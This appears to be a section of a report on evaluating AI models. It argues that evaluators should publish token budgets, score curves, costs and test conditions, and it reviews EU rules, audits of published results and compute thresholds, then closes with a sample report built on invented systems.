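The right budget for a test depends on what the reader wants to know, and an evaluator can't run a separate test for every reader. But a report can serve most readers if it gives the raw figures and the test conditions. Researchers and governments have published several lists of what to disclose. Most include settings and some include score curves, but few include cost in dollars.

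### Calls for curves and limits

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, Noam Brown of OpenAI argued that single-number benchmarks hide trends in both capability and safety. He proposed plotting performance against compute and having companies update their preparedness frameworks, their policies for responding to dangerous abilities, to account for users who spend heavily.

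McFadyen and colleagues also ask for curves, and for comparisons of old and new models over the same wide range of budgets. A curve stops readers from mistaking a capped score for the limit of a model's ability. This matters most on long tasks. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a report based on a limit of 10 million would have shown only failures.

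A curve doesn't show how a system was allowed to use its tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to state and justify how many answers a model may submit, what feedback it gets, and whether the tokens go to one long run or several short ones. Published TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro evaluations usually state a limit in hours or turns instead of a token count, so to compare budgets the team had to estimate from its own runs how many tokens a model would have used within those limits. The estimates ranged from 932,000 to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and from 473,000 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro.

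*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the details that matter even for plain questions and answers: the generation budget, what happens when a response reaches it, the rule for extracting the answer, the exact model version and the uncertainty. Without the first two, a reader can't tell whether a model can't answer a question or ran out of tokens before giving its answer.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026) already reports scores at several spending caps and tells the model at each step how many tokens remain. This addresses METR's warning that agents may plan differently when they know their budget, but separate runs at each cap cost more than reading the whole curve from one set of long runs. Each increase in the cap improved scores. But at any single cap, models scored lower on tasks where they used more tokens, because harder tasks take more tokens and still fail more often. A reader who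 saw results from only one cap might conclude that spending more lowers scores.

A report should also disclose both the cost cap and the actual cost, because a run can reach its token limit after spending much less than the cap. *APEX-Accounting* converts a dollar cap into a token limit by assuming that 90% of tokens are input. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, a $1 cap would allow about 89,000 tokens. Using all of them would cost about 9 cents if only 1% were output and 95% of the input came from the cache.

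### What the rules require

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part on large-scale risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies that sign it accept these provisions on testing:

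| Provision | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Appendix 3.2 | Use state-of-the-art elicitation, "such as by adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools" |
| Appendix 3.2 | At least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" |
| Appendix 3.4 | Give its testers "adequate compute budgets, including to allow for sufficiently long model evaluation runs" |
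| Measure 7.3 | Describe "how the model was elicited" in a report on the model, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation |
| Measure 7.6 | Update the report if its safety case weakens, for example because more inference compute has materially changed the model's capabilities |
| Measure 7.7 | Give the report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models |

The second provision matters most. If the scenario is a criminal group with $10,000 to spend, a company can't rely on a hacking test that stops each run at $10. But none of these provisions sets a number of tokens or requires companies to report a score curve or the cost of a run. A company could describe its elicitation in a paragraph, and the AI Office would have to judge whether the budget was adequate.

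The Code also requires each company to adopt a safety framework that says when the company will run lighter tests between full assessments. Growth in inference compute is one of the permitted triggers. The framework's required contents don't include the budget for those tests.

The Code lets a company skip independent outside testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no more than negligibly higher on light-weight benchmarks. But two models can score the same at a small budget and differently at a large one. The Code's elicitation rules apply to these benchmarks too, and companies must leave a safety margin for measurement error. Comparing the models at several budgets would address the problem more directly.

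Signing the Code of Practice is optional. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may show by other means that they comply with the Act, and the Commission's enforcement was due to start on 2 August 2026.

Guidance outside the EU is voluntary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, has published advice for independent evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says that "Evaluators should report reasoning effort settings alongside results". Readers could then see when a comparison used Claude Opus 5 at high effort and Opus 5.5 at medium. Evaluators should also name the company that served the model, since providers may run the same model with different context lengths or compressed parameters. They should report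 uncertainty and explain how they combined several attempts into one score.

The Network's advice doesn't cover evaluations of agents, where budgets matter most, and it treats as an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that covers agents and has a section on analyzing and reporting results. In a second document, on intervals, NIST applied a statistical model that separates differences between questions from other noise to 22 language models on three benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

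### What developers publish

Published results fall well short of these lists. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the basic settings needed to reproduce it, such as the prompt template, the maximum number of tokens and the reasoning setting. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of the settings and the developers supplied none.

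Some of the missing settings may appear in developers' own documents but not in the shared database that the audit used. The gaps still matter because readers usually have no second result to check a score against, as 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time. The settings listed above also describe a single response, so a complete record could still omit an agent's total budget.

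Safety tests get somewhat fuller treatment. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared companies' reports with the Code's elicitation rule. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described flexible token limits in its hacking tests. For some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it reported whether any of five attempts succeeded. Readers can see from this that the testers varied the compute, but not how the score changed with it.

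Launch announcements are thinner, and the results table for Claude Fable 5.2, for example, leaves out tokens and dollars.

### Rules that rest on training compute

Some rules use a single number to determine which models need testing. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected the duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that the threshold may soon cover hundreds of models, many far from the frontier.

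Inference spending creates the opposite error, since a model below the threshold can perform like one above it if a user pays for more tokens. Ord develops this concern in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay for Forethought. In MIRI's analysis, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million. MIRI describes this as about 25 times as many tokens, but the figures differ by a factor of 14, so evading a threshold this way costs less than MIRI's summary suggests.

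MIRI nevertheless concludes that training-compute thresholds remain useful, because extra inference can't fully make up for less training. A developer also knows the training compute before release, while each user decides how much inference to buy. These are good reasons to use training compute to decide which models to examine first, though a model below the threshold may still be dangerous if a user spends heavily on inference. EU law allows for such cases, and the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can also be decisive in designating it as a systemic risk.

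MIRI is less reassuring about a second way around thresholds. A developer could run an existing model for a long time to produce high-quality training data, then train a better model on that data with no more compute than before. MIRI found no direct evidence that companies do this, but the falling cost of inference makes it easier.

### Objections to fuller reporting

The cost of measuring curves is a serious obstacle. Signal to Noise, a newsletter, quotes Brown's estimate that testing new models with a budget of $1 million per attempt could cost billions of dollars per model. For example, 24 attempts at each of 200 problems would cost $4.8 billion.

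Most evaluations don't need to go that far, and a high token limit costs less than it seems to. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback, fewer than 8% reached the limit on four of the five main benchmarks, and nearly all the others stopped because the model kept submitting the same answer. On the fifth, TerminalBench, 34.5% of runs reached the limit.

This helps less on tasks that do require a lot of work. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the blogger joelbkr gives the example of WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine learning problems. Each would take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of labor, while agents spend at most a few dollars per run. joelbkr doesn't blame the benchmark's author, since many attempts at many tasks quickly become expensive. AISI is trying to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs, and to find the smallest budget at which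 the range of tasks a model can solve stops growing. Until such methods work, an evaluator who can't afford longer runs can at least report how many runs hit the limit.

Many readers, including regulators, want one number, so Reuel and colleagues present the same record differently to researchers and to policy readers. Readers can also use a curve to answer a yes-or-no question once someone sets a budget. For example, a regulator could ask whether any system scores 90% with at most 40,000 tokens per question. Choosing that budget means judging who might misuse the system, and it seems better for the regulator to make that judgment openly than for an evaluator to make it by setting a default.

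Companies may regard their costs as commercial secrets, but an evaluator does not need to know what a company spends on chips. Buyers and attackers pay the list price, so the evaluator can calculate their costs from that price and the token counts. For an unreleased model with no price, the token counts are enough. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the full report subject to confidentiality rules, which protects trade secrets but leaves other readers with less information.

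Prices also go out of date. MIRI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index falls by a median factor of 73 a year, so a result that costs $1,000 today might cost $14 next year. The rate is very uncertain, as a weighted average gave a factor of 32,000 a year, or 27 without one outlying score level. Evaluators can reduce the problem by publishing the date of the prices and the number of fresh input, cached input and output tokens, so that anyone can recalculate the cost.

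### A model report

The table applies these recommendations to the four invented systems, assuming a test of 1,000 questions. The scores and average token counts are the same as before. The limits, the failure counts and the spread of token use used to calculate the token intervals are newly invented.

| | Guesser | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 250 | 600 | 800 | 920 |
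| 95% interval for the score | 22.3–27.7% | 57.0–63.0% | 77.5–82.5% | 90.3–93.7% |
| Wrong answers | 750 | 400 | 80 | 50 |
| Runs stopped by the limit | 0 | 0 | 120 | 30 |
| Token limit per question | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Average tokens, including failures | 1 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 95% interval for average tokens | 1 | 190–210 | 920–1,080 | 9,500–10,500 |
| Cost of the whole test | $0.04 | $8 | $40 | $400 |

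The table should be reported with its test conditions. Each system answered every question once, at its default effort, with no tools, scaffold or feedback. Random guessing scores 25%. Costs are based on the 1 December 2026 price of $40 per million output tokens and exclude input tokens.

Counting the runs stopped by the limit takes no extra work and shows where more testing would be useful. If a system works the same way under a higher limit, raising the limit can only help on questions where it ran out of tokens. Small's score therefore could not rise, while Large's could rise by at most 3 points and Medium's by at most 12. Medium also had a tenth of Large's limit, so the evaluator reruns it with 40,000 tokens. These results are invented too.

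| Score with a limit of | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 40,000 tokens | Average tokens at 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 62% | 80% | 88% | 2,300 |
| Large | 3% | 35% | 92% | 10,000 |

Compared with Medium's first result, each extra correct answer from Large took 75,000 tokens, or $3. Compared with Medium's rerun at the higher limit, each took 192,500 tokens, or $7.70. Someone who values a correct answer at $5 would therefore choose Large based on the first result, but Medium based on the rerun.

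A safety evaluator would also reconsider if 90% marks a dangerous level of ability. Medium's first interval ended at 82.5%, but the new one, from 86.0% to 90.0%, reaches that threshold.

Several mistakes described earlier would have been easy to spot with a report like this.

| Mistake | Entry that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Ranking Guesser first by accuracy per token | Score beside the 25% chance score |
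| Treating Gemini 2.5 Pro's unfinished puzzles as wrong answers | Runs stopped by the limit |
| Making a weak system look cheap by averaging only its successes | Average tokens, including failures |
| Comparing GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in different scaffolds | Scaffold |
| Counting cached tokens twice, or mixing old and new prices | Tokens of each type and the date of the prices |
| Treating a small lead on a frontier as real | Intervals |

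A paired comparison such as McNemar's test, which the last row calls for, requires the result for each question, and the table doesn't provide that. Publishing full logs would supply these results and let outsiders correct the costs, as they did for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. But logs can leak the questions into the training data of future models. An evaluator who needs to keep the questions private can instead publish each system's grade, token counts and reason for stopping on each question, with the questions identified only by number.
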